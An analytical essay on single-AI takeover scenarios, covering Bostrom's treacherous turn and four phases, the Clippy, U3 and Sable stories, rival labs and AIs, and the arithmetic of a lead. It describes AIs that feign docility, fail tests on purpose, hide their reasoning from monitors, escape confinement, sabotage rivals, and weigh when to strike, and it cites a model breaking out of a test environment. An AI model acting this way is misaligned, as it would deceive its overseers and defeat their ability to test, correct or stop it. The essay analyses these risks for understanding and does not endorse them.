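# Stories in which one AI takes over the world, and what they do with its rivals

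## What a single-AI takeover story is

A single-AI takeover story is an account, usually fictional, of how one artificial intelligence gains control of the world against the wishes of the people who built it. The best-known early version is in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what might follow once machines can outthink people, and several writers have since told their own. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals most people would reject come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. In a single-AI story, one system makes all of those decisions, so the writer has to explain what happens to the other developers of powerful AI and to the AIs they have already built.

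### Terms

A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended. For example, a company might train a system to raise production, and the system might keep raising it after the factories have begun to use up the drinking water. Here the makers chose a poor objective and the system learned it faithfully. Training can also leave a system with a goal that nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown. The difference probably matters little to how a takeover unfolds, since either kind of AI would have reason to gather power first. It may matter for bargaining, because an opponent who understands an AI's goal can offer to advance it or threaten to obstruct it, and "more production" is easier to understand than a goal that arose by accident in training.

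*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. If an AI matched a good engineer on Monday and outperformed all engineers combined by Wednesday, that would be a fast takeoff.

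The usual explanation for such a short transition is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves the process that makes it more capable, so that gains feed further gains. For example, an AI might write better training software, use it to train a successor, and give the successor the same job. In Bostrom's model, the important moment is the "crossover", after which the AI drives most of its own further growth. A single system then matches and later exceeds the capability of all of human civilisation. Bostrom drew this as a curve, and *Superintelligence 6* treats its shape as probably an example, not a prediction.

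Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes how he uses it in *Superintelligence 7*. The standard example is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog essay on a later AI scenario, puts superintelligence in the same class as that monopoly. But the monopoly may not have been decisive. One reader of Grace's summary objected that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942. This was never tested, and it is hard to know whether a large advantage is decisive until somebody uses it.

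Bostrom separated the question of whether one project will gain a decisive advantage from whether it will use that advantage to form a *singleton*, because the United States did not try to take over the world with its bombs. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gave that agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton need not be an AI or a tyranny, since a democratic world republic would qualify as well as a world dictatorship. But an AI that dominated the world today and could not stop a second AI from growing up to challenge it would not be a singleton, because it would lack the first power. Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a group of humans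 to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton.

A *unipolar* world has one dominant power, and a *multipolar* world has several, none of which can overrule the others. Any world under a singleton is unipolar. The Cold War was multipolar, with two nuclear powers that could each destroy the other. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a single dominant AI system with a fairly stable balance in which many AIs compete and cooperate well past the point of superintelligence.

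### Four stories

The first is Bostrom's takeover sequence in *Superintelligence*, a schematic scenario inside a work of philosophy. Bostrom wanted to show that an AI with certain abilities could go from a laboratory project to control of the world. One way is a *treacherous turn*, in which the AI cooperates while weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. He left the particulars open. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's instalment on the chapter with the sequence, still listed the concrete paths by which an AI might gain influence over world affairs as a subject for further research.

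In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Gwern described one such path in a short story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*. Its AI, a product of automated experiments at a technology company, comes to model itself on "Clippy", an imaginary AI that wants to make paperclips. Gwern wanted to illustrate a very fast takeoff and help readers imagine it without invented science, so he aimed to use only kinds of neural network, and effects of making networks larger, that researchers already knew about.

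Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, published online in early 2025, reads as a warning. Over about two years, a company trains a powerful model called U3 through loops of self-improvement. People at the company worry about U3's goals and about its internal reasoning, which they can't read. The company sets most of those worries aside because of commercial and geopolitical competition, while U3 pretends to cooperate.

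In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle part of the book is a story about an AI named Sable, meant to illustrate their warning. On the book's companion website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that the arguments in the first part "are what ultimately carry the case". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on vague theory and parable, and for devoting a third of its structure to one fictional AI.

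None of these authors offers the details as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares say this most explicitly. In *Resources for Part II*, another page of the companion site, they say that the scenario "isn't a prediction", because each choice in a plot may look plausible alone, but every choice makes the whole path less likely. If a story has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

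*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does predict the ending. According to SuperSummary's guide, a closing passage compares humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human. The person will lose, even though nobody can predict which moves Stockfish will make. The comparison assumes that humanity faces one opponent, or at least that all its opponents play together. A reader can accept that humans would lose to superintelligent AI and still doubt that one AI would beat all the others.

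### Takeover by many systems, and by degrees

"One AI" here means a single strategic actor, which can run on many machines. Gwern's Clippy spreads to roughly a billion hijacked devices and remains one contender because its copies share a goal and coordinate. Copies of the same program are not a single actor if they serve different ends. Grace pointed out that all the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive advantage, because different owners might direct them to different ends.

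Takeover scenarios differ mainly in how suddenly AI abilities rise, whether one system or many end up in control, and what kind of misalignment drives them. In the classic single-AI case, one system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like the present one. People sometimes call this the "brain in a box". A single AI can also take over after a gradual takeoff. In a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, many misaligned AIs already work throughout the economy, each with some incentive to obey the rules, until one of them manages to buy more computing hardware and put more resources into improving itself. It pulls ahead of the others and eventually defeats all opposition.

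Other scenarios have no single winner. The researcher Andrew Critch imagined a "flash economy", in which several systems become superintelligent over a few months, slowly enough for abilities to spread from one system to another. Each system runs a large part of some industry, and groups of them agree to divide the Earth and the space above it. Humans die out as the machine economy uses up farmland, water and oxygen. Critch's "production web" is a similar but slower scenario.

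Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two further routes. In one, companies and governments hand more and more work to AIs that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as a fall in *reported* crime. Humans lose control gradually, with no clear moment when it happens. In the other, many AIs come out of training with goals that nobody chose, seek influence as a means to those goals, and behave well as long as that is useful to them. Then a war, a disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, after which humans can no longer get rid of the AIs. This resembles a treacherous turn involving many systems, with no single AI directing them.

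Even Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a route of this kind. They mention that their story could have opened in other ways, including with slow progress and no breakthrough until, one ordinary Tuesday, AIs acting together could cut humanity out if they tried.

The AI safety and governance researchers surveyed in *Existential Risks from AI* (2021), by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett, saw a fast takeover by a single AI as one danger among several. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among scenarios. On average they gave 16% to a superintelligence of Bostrom's type, 16% to Christiano's influence-seeking systems and 18% to his gradual loss of control. War and misuse together received 26%, and the rest went to "other", which included some variations on the first three.

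The idea that the first superintelligence wins has supporters well outside this circle. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first *actor* with superintelligence, normally a state or a company, to gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep control of its AI. The "extinction" camp expects much the same pace of progress but expects humans to lose control, either to one AI that attacks suddenly or to many that are gradually given power. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over a great deal of human work, but rejects the assumption behind every single-winner story, that AI will let one actor overrule the rest.

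### The question of rivals

Christiano pointed out in a guest contribution to Grace's summary that the first group to have a new technology does not normally take over the world. Inventions usually spread, because their owners sell or license them and because a small group, even one with a technical edge, does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He argued that anyone who thinks AI will be different has to say what is unusual about it.

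A single-AI takeover story has to explain what stops the second-best lab and the second-best AI from preventing a single winner. A *rival lab* is another company or state that is developing comparable AI. It may catch up, or its government may attack the front-runner before it wins. A *rival AI* is another AI system with different goals and enough ability to affect who wins. It may notice what the front-runner is doing, warn people, fight back, or hold out for a share. A story that removes the rival labs may still leave rival AIs, since a lab may go bankrupt while a copy of its model is still running somewhere.

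There are five answers, and an author can combine them.

The winner may simply improve faster than its rivals. Its *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the front-runner has now, and people hope or fear that self-improvement will stretch a short lead into an unbeatable one. In the dominance camp's view, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, once AIs do the research, the pace of progress depends on the best AI available, so whoever has it moves fastest and the gap keeps widening. This works only if followers cannot catch up by learning the leader's methods or stealing its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Speed therefore determines much of the plot. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version, and that Sable could plausibly have leapt to superintelligence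 almost at once. A faster Sable would have needed far less of a plan for dealing with its competitors.

The slower one uses sabotage. In SuperSummary's outline, Sable corrupts other companies' training runs, stirs up scandals, sets researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chips. Sabotage gives the AI more time without an open fight it might lose. But it has to reach every serious competitor and go unnoticed for as long as humans could still respond.

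Striking a rival openly takes less patience. When LevAIthan, a government AI kept under heavy restraint, raises an alarm, Gwern's Clippy destroys its supercomputer before its overseers act. Rivals that are behind also have a reason to strike early. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this to a nuclear arms race, in which a country that hears its enemy will have the bomb next year can surrender or try something desperate, while a country that already has the bomb is tempted to use it before the other catches up. A story with an early strike therefore usually needs a good deal of concealment too, so that rivals don't see the front-runner coming and move first.

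A winner can also absorb a rival by taking over its hardware, its staff or the model itself, so that the rival no longer acts separately. Sable does this to its own successor. When its maker, the company Galvanic, is preparing a new model, Sable secretly replaces the weights with a design of its own. A front-runner's successor may have different goals, which makes it a potential rival, and probably the nearest one.

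The rivals may instead strike a bargain. Two AIs that would each lose heavily in a war might prefer to divide what they want, as the systems in Critch's flash economy do. The result is multipolar, but it could become a singleton without any one AI beating the rest if the bargain bound them tightly enough. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers many agents who all follow one self-enforcing code, provided that the code coordinates their behaviour across the whole world.

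## Bostrom's takeover sequence and the treacherous turn

In his own takeover scenario, in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent machine wants to seize power in a world where it has no peers yet. The scenario includes no war or bargain between AIs. Bostrom asks only whether the machine could succeed, and leaves its motives to the next chapter.

### The six superpowers

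Bostrom thought that people would learn little about a superintelligence from a score such as IQ, because nobody would know what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do. He instead listed six strategically useful tasks and said that a system that excels enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | What the AI is good at | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research | The means to make itself more intelligent |
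| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, and victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
| Hacking | Finding flaws in computer systems | Hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance and space travel |
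| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people pay for | Money to buy influence, services and hardware |

An AI doesn't need to start with all six abilities. One that excels at AI research could use that skill to build any it lacks, including social ones. An AI that is good only at strategy could manoeuvre to become the system its programmers choose to improve.

*Superintelligence 8* notes that Bostrom counts these abilities as superpowers only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. "The rest" includes every other AI. Suppose that all human researchers together produce 100 units of technology research a year, and that one AI produces 1,000, ten times as much. If a second AI then starts producing 900, the first is still as good at research as it was before, but it no longer has the superpower, because everyone else combined now produces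 1,000 units too. Bostrom himself concludes that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time. Two evenly matched superintelligences would have none, although either could overwhelm humanity if the other did not exist.

In a note he allows a looser usage, in which two AIs can both have a superpower relative to part of the world, such as human civilisation without the other AI. This usage suits some of the six superpowers better than others. He measures social manipulation against the people the AI wants to influence, and hacking against computer security experts, and two AIs could both far outclass those people. But he measures research and economic output against everyone else's combined. So two AIs might both be able to talk their way past any human guard while neither could outbuild the other.

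Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that human brains are only slightly better equipped than those of other animals, yet this slight difference gave humans control of the planet. Davis replied that brains had grown much more than that before humans appeared, without any such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might stand to a person as an elephant stands to a mouse. Bostrom defines a superpower by how well a system performs, so Davis can agree about everything a superpower would allow and still doubt that intelligence would provide one.

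### The four phases

In the *pre-criticality* phase, researchers build a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own intelligence. It has little power at this stage, and human programmers guide its development and do most of the hard work. The AI takes over more of this work as it grows more capable. The phase ends when the AI becomes better than the programmers at designing AI.

In the next phase, *recursive self-improvement*, the AI's capability increases rapidly. It gains the intelligence amplification superpower first and uses it to develop the other five. By the end of this phase it is strongly superintelligent. Bostrom no longer mentions the programmers, and he does not mention any other laboratory.

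During *covert preparation* the AI has a plan and needs the means to carry it out. Bostrom assumes the plan is not so stupid that people today can foresee why it would fail, which he says rules out many science fiction stories in which humans win. The AI hides how intelligent it has become and pretends to be docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to release it or finds its own way out. It then gathers hardware, money and a way to act in the physical world, through machines or through people it pays or deceives. Bostrom thinks one compliant helper would probably be enough. The phase ends when the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy.

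In *overt implementation* the AI pursues its goals openly and at full scale. It might begin with a strike that kills humanity, using a weapon it has developed and deployed in secret. The same strike would eliminate "any automatic systems humans have created that could offer intelligent opposition". This clause is the sequence's only reference to other AIs. If the AI were certain that humans could not interfere, it might not bother to attack them, and they would die as it covered the Earth with power plants and computing facilities. It could also take power more slowly, by manipulating politics, markets and the flow of information. This is the last phase, because nobody is left to stop the AI from spreading through space.

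Bostrom warned readers not to fixate on these details. A superintelligence would probably think of something better, so any plan a human invents can only set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently the AI could win. One weak-looking step is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the scenario. This argument is weaker when the AI has a peer, because the peer would also think of better defences than any human could.

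### The treacherous turn

In the four phases, the AI starts to hide only after it has become superintelligent. Chapter 8 deals with an earlier and more delicate period, when the AI's makers could still stop it. A sensible developer would test the AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an argument that this would not work. He gives it in prose, but it can be set out in steps:

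1. The AI has final goals (things it wants for their own sake) that conflict with what its makers want, and it could achieve them far better if it controlled the world.
2. While it is weak, its makers can shut it down or change it, and they would do so if they knew its goals.
3. The AI understands its situation and can plan ahead.
4. Good behaviour makes its makers more likely to trust it, release it and give it resources.
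5. Therefore the AI will behave well while it is weak.
6. An AI with harmless goals would behave well too.
7. Therefore good behaviour in tests does little to show which kind of AI the makers have.
8. Once the AI is strong enough that nobody can stop it, good behaviour no longer gains it anything.
9. Therefore it will strike at that point.

Good behaviour is evidence of good goals only to the extent that an AI with bad goals would have behaved worse. Suppose that, before testing, a laboratory thinks there is an 80% chance that its AI is harmless, a 10% chance that it is misaligned and clumsy, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and able to hide it. A long series of tests would expose the clumsy AI but could not distinguish between the other two. If the AI passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 20% to about 11%. More tests of the same kind will not reduce that chance further,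 because any misaligned AI that passed is the more dangerous kind, which can hide its misalignment.

The treacherous turn depends on nearly perfect concealment. If a deceptive AI had even a 5% chance of giving itself away in each test, and the tests were independent, it would get through a hundred of them less than 1% of the time. Passing them all would then be strong evidence that the AI was harmless. But the tests might not be independent, because an AI that has learned to recognize one test may well recognize the next. In that case, a hundred tests could provide little more evidence than a few.

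Bostrom suggested several ways an AI might deceive its makers. It could fail the harder tests on purpose so that they underestimated it. If it suspected that they were monitoring its internal workings, it could adjust its thinking. Bostrom thought the AI would be vulnerable when it first realized that it needed to hide something, a moment he called the "conception of deception", because until then it would have had no reason to hide that realization. Its makers could catch it then if they were watching and understood what they saw, but he expected the AI to hide the evidence quickly.

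An AI could also turn on its makers without deceiving them during testing. Bostrom imagined one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its makers could have read its every thought in the early months and found nothing wrong, because the plan did not exist yet.

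Experience with earlier systems could make the test results look more convincing than they should. In Bostrom's example, self-driving cars have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and military robots hit fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and those who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong. When a team then tests a much more capable AI and finds it well behaved, the result fits a well-documented trend. Bostrom accepted that the trend could be real but argued that it could reverse once an AI became smart enough to behave strategically.

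Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn includes its outcome, in which the AI "strikes, forms a singleton" and begins to remake the world to suit its goals. This is partly a matter of timing, since an AI that waits until resistance is hopeless will not have to share power with anyone who resists. The rest of his reasoning comes from chapter 5, where he asked why human groups often fail to exploit a large advantage. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, and conquest brings losses even for the winner. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 of 100 plotters can dispossess the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25, so each plotter has some reason to leave the existing rules alone.

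None of this would necessarily restrain an AI. It may value the last unit of resources as much as the first, and if it is a unified agent, it has no factions. With enough technical superiority, it could also win with little loss. It would have a reason to remove anything that might threaten it later, most obviously a second superintelligence.

### Objections and replies

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compared Bostrom's argument to one from the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good God would not allow suffering that serves no greater good, and that much of the world's suffering seems to serve none. "Sceptical theists" reply that people cannot conclude that suffering is pointless because it seems so, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Their critics answer that such scepticism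 is hard to confine to questions about God. A person who found a dying child tied to a tree could not be sure it was right to help, because the child's suffering might be necessary for some unknown good.

On Danaher's reading, Bostrom blocks a very similar inference, that an AI is harmless because it seems harmless, and he also does so by appealing to a mind far more capable than a human one. Danaher saw two possible consequences. The first is that the argument leads to absurdity. If an AI can hide its intelligence while it waits to act, then perhaps IBM's quiz-playing program Watson or Google's self-driving car is already doing so. He called this a restricted form of David Hume's doubt that past sunrises can show that the sun will rise tomorrow. Engineers rely on such inferences all the time, with fairly good results, so on this view we should reject the treacherous turn, although we could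 keep other worries about AI.

The other consequence is that Bostrom is right and has not worried enough. In that case, people should shut down all AI research, because they could never tell whether an AI that helped them in the short term would be good for them in the long term. Danaher did not choose between the two consequences. He wanted people in the debate to decide how probable a scenario has to be before it should influence what anyone does.

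Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI risk, replied that people understand existing systems well enough to be confident that none has crossed this threshold. Danaher, summarizing his own paper for IEET, a technology ethics institute, conceded that he had pushed the point too far, but he still suspected that nobody had a good idea of what to look for. Sotala's reply is strongest for systems like Watson and weakens as developers build systems whose reasoning they cannot follow.

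The comparison with Hume seems to me the weakest part of the objection.

Bostrom distrusts the record of a tested AI because the AI benefits from passing, whereas the sun gains nothing by rising while people watch. People allow for the same incentive in a new employee on probation, or a restaurant that knows when the inspector is coming, without giving up induction in general. Danaher himself noticed a difference between God and an AI that helps Bostrom. If God made everything, then everything in the world is some evidence about God's character, but the only evidence a tested AI provides is its behaviour in an artificial setting.

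Bostrom's claim is also too weak to support the charge of absurdity. In a note to chapter 9, he included behavioural tests as one safety measure among several. If an AI misbehaves during development, something is clearly wrong, but good behaviour does not show that all is well. These replies do not answer Danaher's request for a standard of probability. The argument shows what an AI would do if it were misaligned, far-sighted and good at concealment, but Bostrom did not estimate how likely an AI is to have all three traits while its makers can still stop it.

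More recent evidence shows that at least some AIs misbehave long before they could take over the world, which gives their makers a warning. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. An AI with a long-term plan would have had good reason to behave well at that stage, when it was too weak to take over. The incident is weaker evidence about AIs with longer-term goals, which Kokotajlo expects to fail far more ambitiously. Developers who remove systems that misbehave openly will also tend to remove the clumsy ones first, as in the example of the 11%.

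### The missing rivals

Bostrom concludes in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence would probably reorganize the Earth's resources to serve its own goals, "at least in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that humans had arranged in advance. This conclusion does not depend on any one takeover plot. The first condition, that the AI has no peers, is also the starting assumption of his scenario. He has some grounds for it, since he argues in chapter 5 that the leading project could well finish far ahead of the next. But if that argument fails, the four phases no longer describe what would happen.

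Restatements of the argument do not always keep the condition. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, includes the premise that a seed superintelligence can take control of any resources on Earth, but does not mention peers. Danaher kept more of the original, writing that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all other intelligences because it was first.

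Bostrom thought that almost any final goal would give an AI a reason to acquire unlimited resources. In chapter 7, however, he added that this is more complicated for an AI that cannot rule out other powerful AIs, because it faces strategic considerations that people do not yet fully understand. Such an AI might find that its rivals had already claimed everything within reach, or that expanding provoked them.

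The treacherous turn has a similar gap. Bostrom's AI reveals itself once *human* opposition is ineffectual, but an AI could reach that point and still lose to another AI. The eighth step of the argument, that nobody can stop it, would then be false.

### The four phases with a peer

Suppose a second AI exists, with different goals and roughly equal ability. In the pre-criticality phase humans still do most of the work, so the second AI mainly changes how people behave. Each laboratory can copy some of the other's ideas. Bostrom expected projects in a close race to skimp on safeguards, which would make an undetected misaligned AI more likely. People could in principle use one AI to check the other, but he doubted that this would be reliable, because AIs that share a flawed specification may all fail in the same way.

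During recursive self-improvement, both AIs may become strongly superintelligent without gaining any superpower in Bostrom's strict sense. Neither can devote itself entirely to growth, because each has to watch the other and protect its designs from theft, and may also try to slow its rival down. But a small difference in speed could compound until the two were no longer peers, and the faster one would then resume the original sequence.

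Covert preparation is the stage that changes most if the AI has a peer. Bostrom's AI has to deceive only humans, who are far less intelligent than it is, but an AI with a peer also has to hide from another superintelligence that wants the same computers and perhaps the same human helpers. People might overlook an odd series of hardware purchases, but a competing buyer would have good reason to investigate. The peer could warn the humans, who may still be able to shut the AI down, or it could keep quiet in return for a share of the gains. The AI would still have one advantage Bostrom identified, that it has no disgruntled employees whom a competitor could bribe, so the peer would have to work out its plans from the outside.

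The covert phase would also last longer. An AI that needs to overpower only humans can stop hiding its aims fairly early, but one with a peer has to wait until it is strong enough to defeat both the humans and the peer.

In overt implementation, the strike has to disable the peer AI along with its copies and backups. If one copy survives with access to hardware, it may retaliate or rebuild. Attacking humans first would reveal the attacker's intentions to its peer and might wreck power stations and factories the attacker needs for the fight. If neither AI can eliminate the other, the result is a multipolar world instead of a singleton, which may be no better for humans, as in Critch's flash economy.

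### Striking early

An AI with no peers loses little by waiting. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that people who expect a rapid takeover overlook how patience benefits a digital entity that does not die. Such an AI could prefer to act covertly and with restraint over periods that humans rarely plan for.

A competitor makes waiting riskier. Suppose that an AI has a 30% chance of winning if it strikes today and would have a 36% chance in a month, but there is a 10% chance that a stronger rival will appear during that month and end its hopes. If it waits, its overall chance is 90% of 36%, or about 32%, so it should wait. If the chance of a stronger rival is 25%, waiting gives it only 27%, so it does better to strike now, even though it is still getting stronger. The two options are equal when the risk of a stronger rival is about one in six.

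The AI's own makers can put it under the same pressure by preparing to replace it. But Bostrom pointed out that an AI might be indifferent to its own termination if it expected its makers to give the next system a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way to make them trust its successor more. An AI whose makers deliberately chose its flawed goal, such as raising production, could therefore accept replacement. One whose goal arose by accident in training has less reason to expect its successor to share that goal, and more reason to act before the new system arrives.

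These numbers assume that the AI gets nothing unless it takes over. If it expected to get half of what it wanted by continuing to obey, a 30% chance of getting everything would be a poor gamble. Bostrom thought that an AI might take risks that a human government would refuse, because the AI's goals might not have diminishing returns. He accepted that if it had no better option, it could rationally choose a plan that would probably fail.

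An early strike would be easier to survive than the one in Bostrom's sequence. An AI that attacks with a 30% chance of success will probably fail, and some of those failures would leave its makers alive and aware of what it had wanted. But the danger would also come sooner, and from a weaker AI than Bostrom had in mind, so people who were waiting for a superintelligence to take precautions might have taken none.

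## How large a lead one project would need

The AI in Bostrom's four phases has no peers. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, he explained how that could happen by comparing the length of a takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next one. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts ten years, the same rival starts six months after the leader, and their takeoffs overlap for nine and a half years.

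Bostrom concluded that if a takeoff is fast, two projects will very probably not go through it at the same time, and that if it is slow, several very probably will. Either outcome is possible if the takeoff lasts months or a few years.

One project can finish its takeoff well before another even if the two takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months of growth up to the crossover and three months of much faster growth after it. The leader starts six months before the follower and reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, when the follower is still three months from the crossover and six months from strong superintelligence. Bostrom thought this lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, and that the leader could use the time to disable its competitors.

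### Gaps in past technology races

To find out how large such gaps usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
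| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom summed these up as gaps of a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But three of the gaps are four months or less and the other three are at least three years, so there isn't really a typical gap. The figures also depend on what counts as catching up. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, and counting that test would cut the 36-month gap to less than a year.

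Mathematical inventions may be a better comparison, because a follower does not have to build factories. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978. The British lead lasted several years, and the academics did not know they were behind.

Bostrom noted that if projects' finishing times follow a bell curve, the expected gap between first and second place shrinks very slowly as more projects join the race. With a standard deviation of one year, it is about eight months for five projects, six and a half months for ten, and a little over four months for a hundred.

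### What widens a gap and what closes it

A follower can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff or steal its work. Bostrom thought an early self-improving AI might be especially easy to steal, since it is software and could fit on a portable drive. Even a follower that learns only that something is possible knows it is worth trying. Governments can also hold a leader back by taxing it, breaking it up or nationalising it. Bostrom thought a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not get hold of.

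Copying the leader may become harder as the gap grows. Bostrom compared the follower to a racing cyclist who has dropped so far back that the riders ahead no longer shield him from the wind. He thought a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the leader closely. One reader of Grace's summary asked why a government with the leader's code couldn't run it. This objection is stronger for today's AI, because a thief who copies the weights gets a finished model. The thief would still need enough chips to run it and the know-how to train the next one.

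The leader can widen the gap by keeping its methods secret, and self-improvement may widen it further. In a simple model by Bostrom, human work doubles an AI's capability every 18 months until the crossover, when the AI begins to contribute as much to its own improvement as the humans do. Its contribution then grows with its capability, so the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and its capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months from the crossover.

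Suppose a second project follows the same curve one month later. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 4% more capable than the follower. By the time the leader's capability has grown a thousandfold, the follower's has grown about 25-fold, so the leader is about 40 times as capable even though the follower is still only one month behind.

This depends on the assumption that improvements keep getting easier as the AI grows. If they stayed equally hard, the AI would grow exponentially, and a project with a one-month lead would stay ahead of its rival by the same ratio throughout. Bostrom said nobody knew the true shape of the curve.

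### From advantage to singleton

A project with a decisive advantage could still choose not to use it. The United States may have had such an advantage from 1945 until the first Soviet bomb in 1949. One way it could have tried to make its dominance permanent, according to Bostrom, was to build up its arsenal and threaten a first strike against any country that began a nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have supported such threats for a few years, and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union straight away.

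The other way was to trade the monopoly for a strong international government, and the United States tried a version of this in 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and no great power could have vetoed punishment for countries that broke the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

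Bostrom thought an AI would be less likely than a human group to hold back from seizing power. Besides diminishing returns, the fear of factions and the burdens of conquest, he thought human groups hold back because they follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefits, or because they stop once they have enough. He added that people are unsure a power grab would work, since even successful revolutions often disappoint the people who start them.

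His point about the harm conquest would do is the most convincing, because that harm depends on the size of the lead. In 1946 conquest would have meant a nuclear war, but he imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. Such a country would find a first strike much more tempting than the United States did.

The point about rules is weaker. Bostrom argued only that an AI *need not* have human scruples, which leaves open how often one would. An AI that learned from human writing and was then trained to follow rules might have picked up some of those scruples.

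Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be less uncertain about its situation than people would be. This seems right for an AI that faces only humans, but another AI with secret abilities would be harder to assess. One reader of a later essay on the subject expected several AIs to have a decisive advantage at different times, and each to let its chance pass because it could not be sure.

### The arithmetic of a lead

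If capability multiplies by *g* every year, a project that is *L* years ahead is *g^L* times as capable as its follower. A lead of the same length therefore gives a much larger advantage in capability when progress is fast.

| Growth per year (*g*) | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 1 year ahead | 4 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 1.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
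| 100 | 1.5 times | 10 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the effects of very fast technological progress, gives growth rates that one could use for *g*. "Effective training compute", the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms, was growing more than tenfold a year. The total research effort of all AIs was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year running an AI took about a tenth as much computation as the year before and companies had about 2.5 times as much hardware. At 25-fold growth, a six-month lead means five times the research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, so a six-month lead at that rate means only about 2% more.

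None of these ratios measures the ability to win a conflict. According to the same paper, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, a model from about four years earlier that wrote grammatical but almost meaningless text. A company that had GPT-4 when everybody else had GPT-2 could not have taken over the world with it, even though its lead would have been far larger than any in the six-month column.

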